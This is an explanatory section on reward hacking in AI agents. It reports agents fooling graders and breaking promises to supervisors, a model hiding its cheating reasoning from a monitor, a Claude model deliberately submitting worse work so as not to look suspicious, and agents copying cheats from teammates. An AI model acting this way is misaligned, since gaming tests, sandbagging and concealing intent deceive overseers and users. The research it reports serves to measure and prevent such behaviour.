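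### How practice finds flaws in the grader

Tests are an imperfect measure of whether a program works. When Yan and colleagues graded 500 repairs known to be correct under different conditions, the results differed for 15, mostly because some tests needed internet access. For two tasks, the tests passed even when nobody had changed the code.

A learner that makes many attempts is likely to find such flaws. Suppose an agent happens to fool the grader once in 100,000 attempts. A person who tried ten tasks a day would need 27 years to make that many attempts. The 1.24 million attempts in Sandman's training runs would produce about twelve such cases.

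Group comparison then reinforces what the agent did. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each success when seven succeed. On a task that the agent can't solve honestly, the only success may be an attempt that fools the grader, and that attempt gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. The next update makes that behaviour more likely in every copy of the agent, because all copies share the same weights. Fooling the grader in this way is called reward hacking. The simulated players that surfed on boxes similarly exploited a flaw in their physics.

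Models may also develop a more general habit of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

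The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They used training rather than an instruction because a model that reads such a claim in its instructions may recognise the test.

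They then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training:

| | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

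The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so it seems to have already assumed that the grader wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, of varying strength, across 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. The model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while its choices between parties other than the grader changed little.

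In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the experiment can't show how much safety training would have changed the result. But Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of the habit in newer models. In one case, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

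Varied training may strengthen the habit. If training covers 1,000 kinds of task, skill at handling dates might earn a reward in only a few of them, while working out what the grader checks could earn one in almost all. Unlike domain randomization, this kind of variety doesn't discourage the habit, because every task still has a grader. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect reward-seeking to grow because it is a general strategy that scores well in many settings, but they did not test whether a more varied mix of tasks increases it.

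The most direct remedy is a better grader. Sandman grades in a separate sandbox, restores the official tests before running them and blocks internet access. It also ignores changes to the tests' configuration, because an earlier agent had used such changes to avoid being tested properly. Before training starts, it checks that a known correct repair passes each task's tests and that the unrepaired code fails them.

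Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches is riskier. In a 2025 experiment, researchers rewarded a model for avoiding reasoning that a monitor would flag as cheating. With enough training, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the grader, so that it is no longer disobeying when it does. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects on other behaviour.

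### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up a cheat from another agent's work, without any change to its weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. They could hand in correct code anyway or report the fault. They could pass only by writing code tailored to the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

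When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

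Agents still copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat still contains working code, so agents may have copied it because it showed them a method, as well as because it seemed to be allowed.

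Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% one round later to 30% three rounds after that. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The habit carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

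Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model.

Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 after a second warning. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

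Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that models could pass only by cheating. Cheating may spread less when models can succeed honestly. Vaid recommends that developers test models in groups where they can see one another's graded work, since a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat almost every time in a group.
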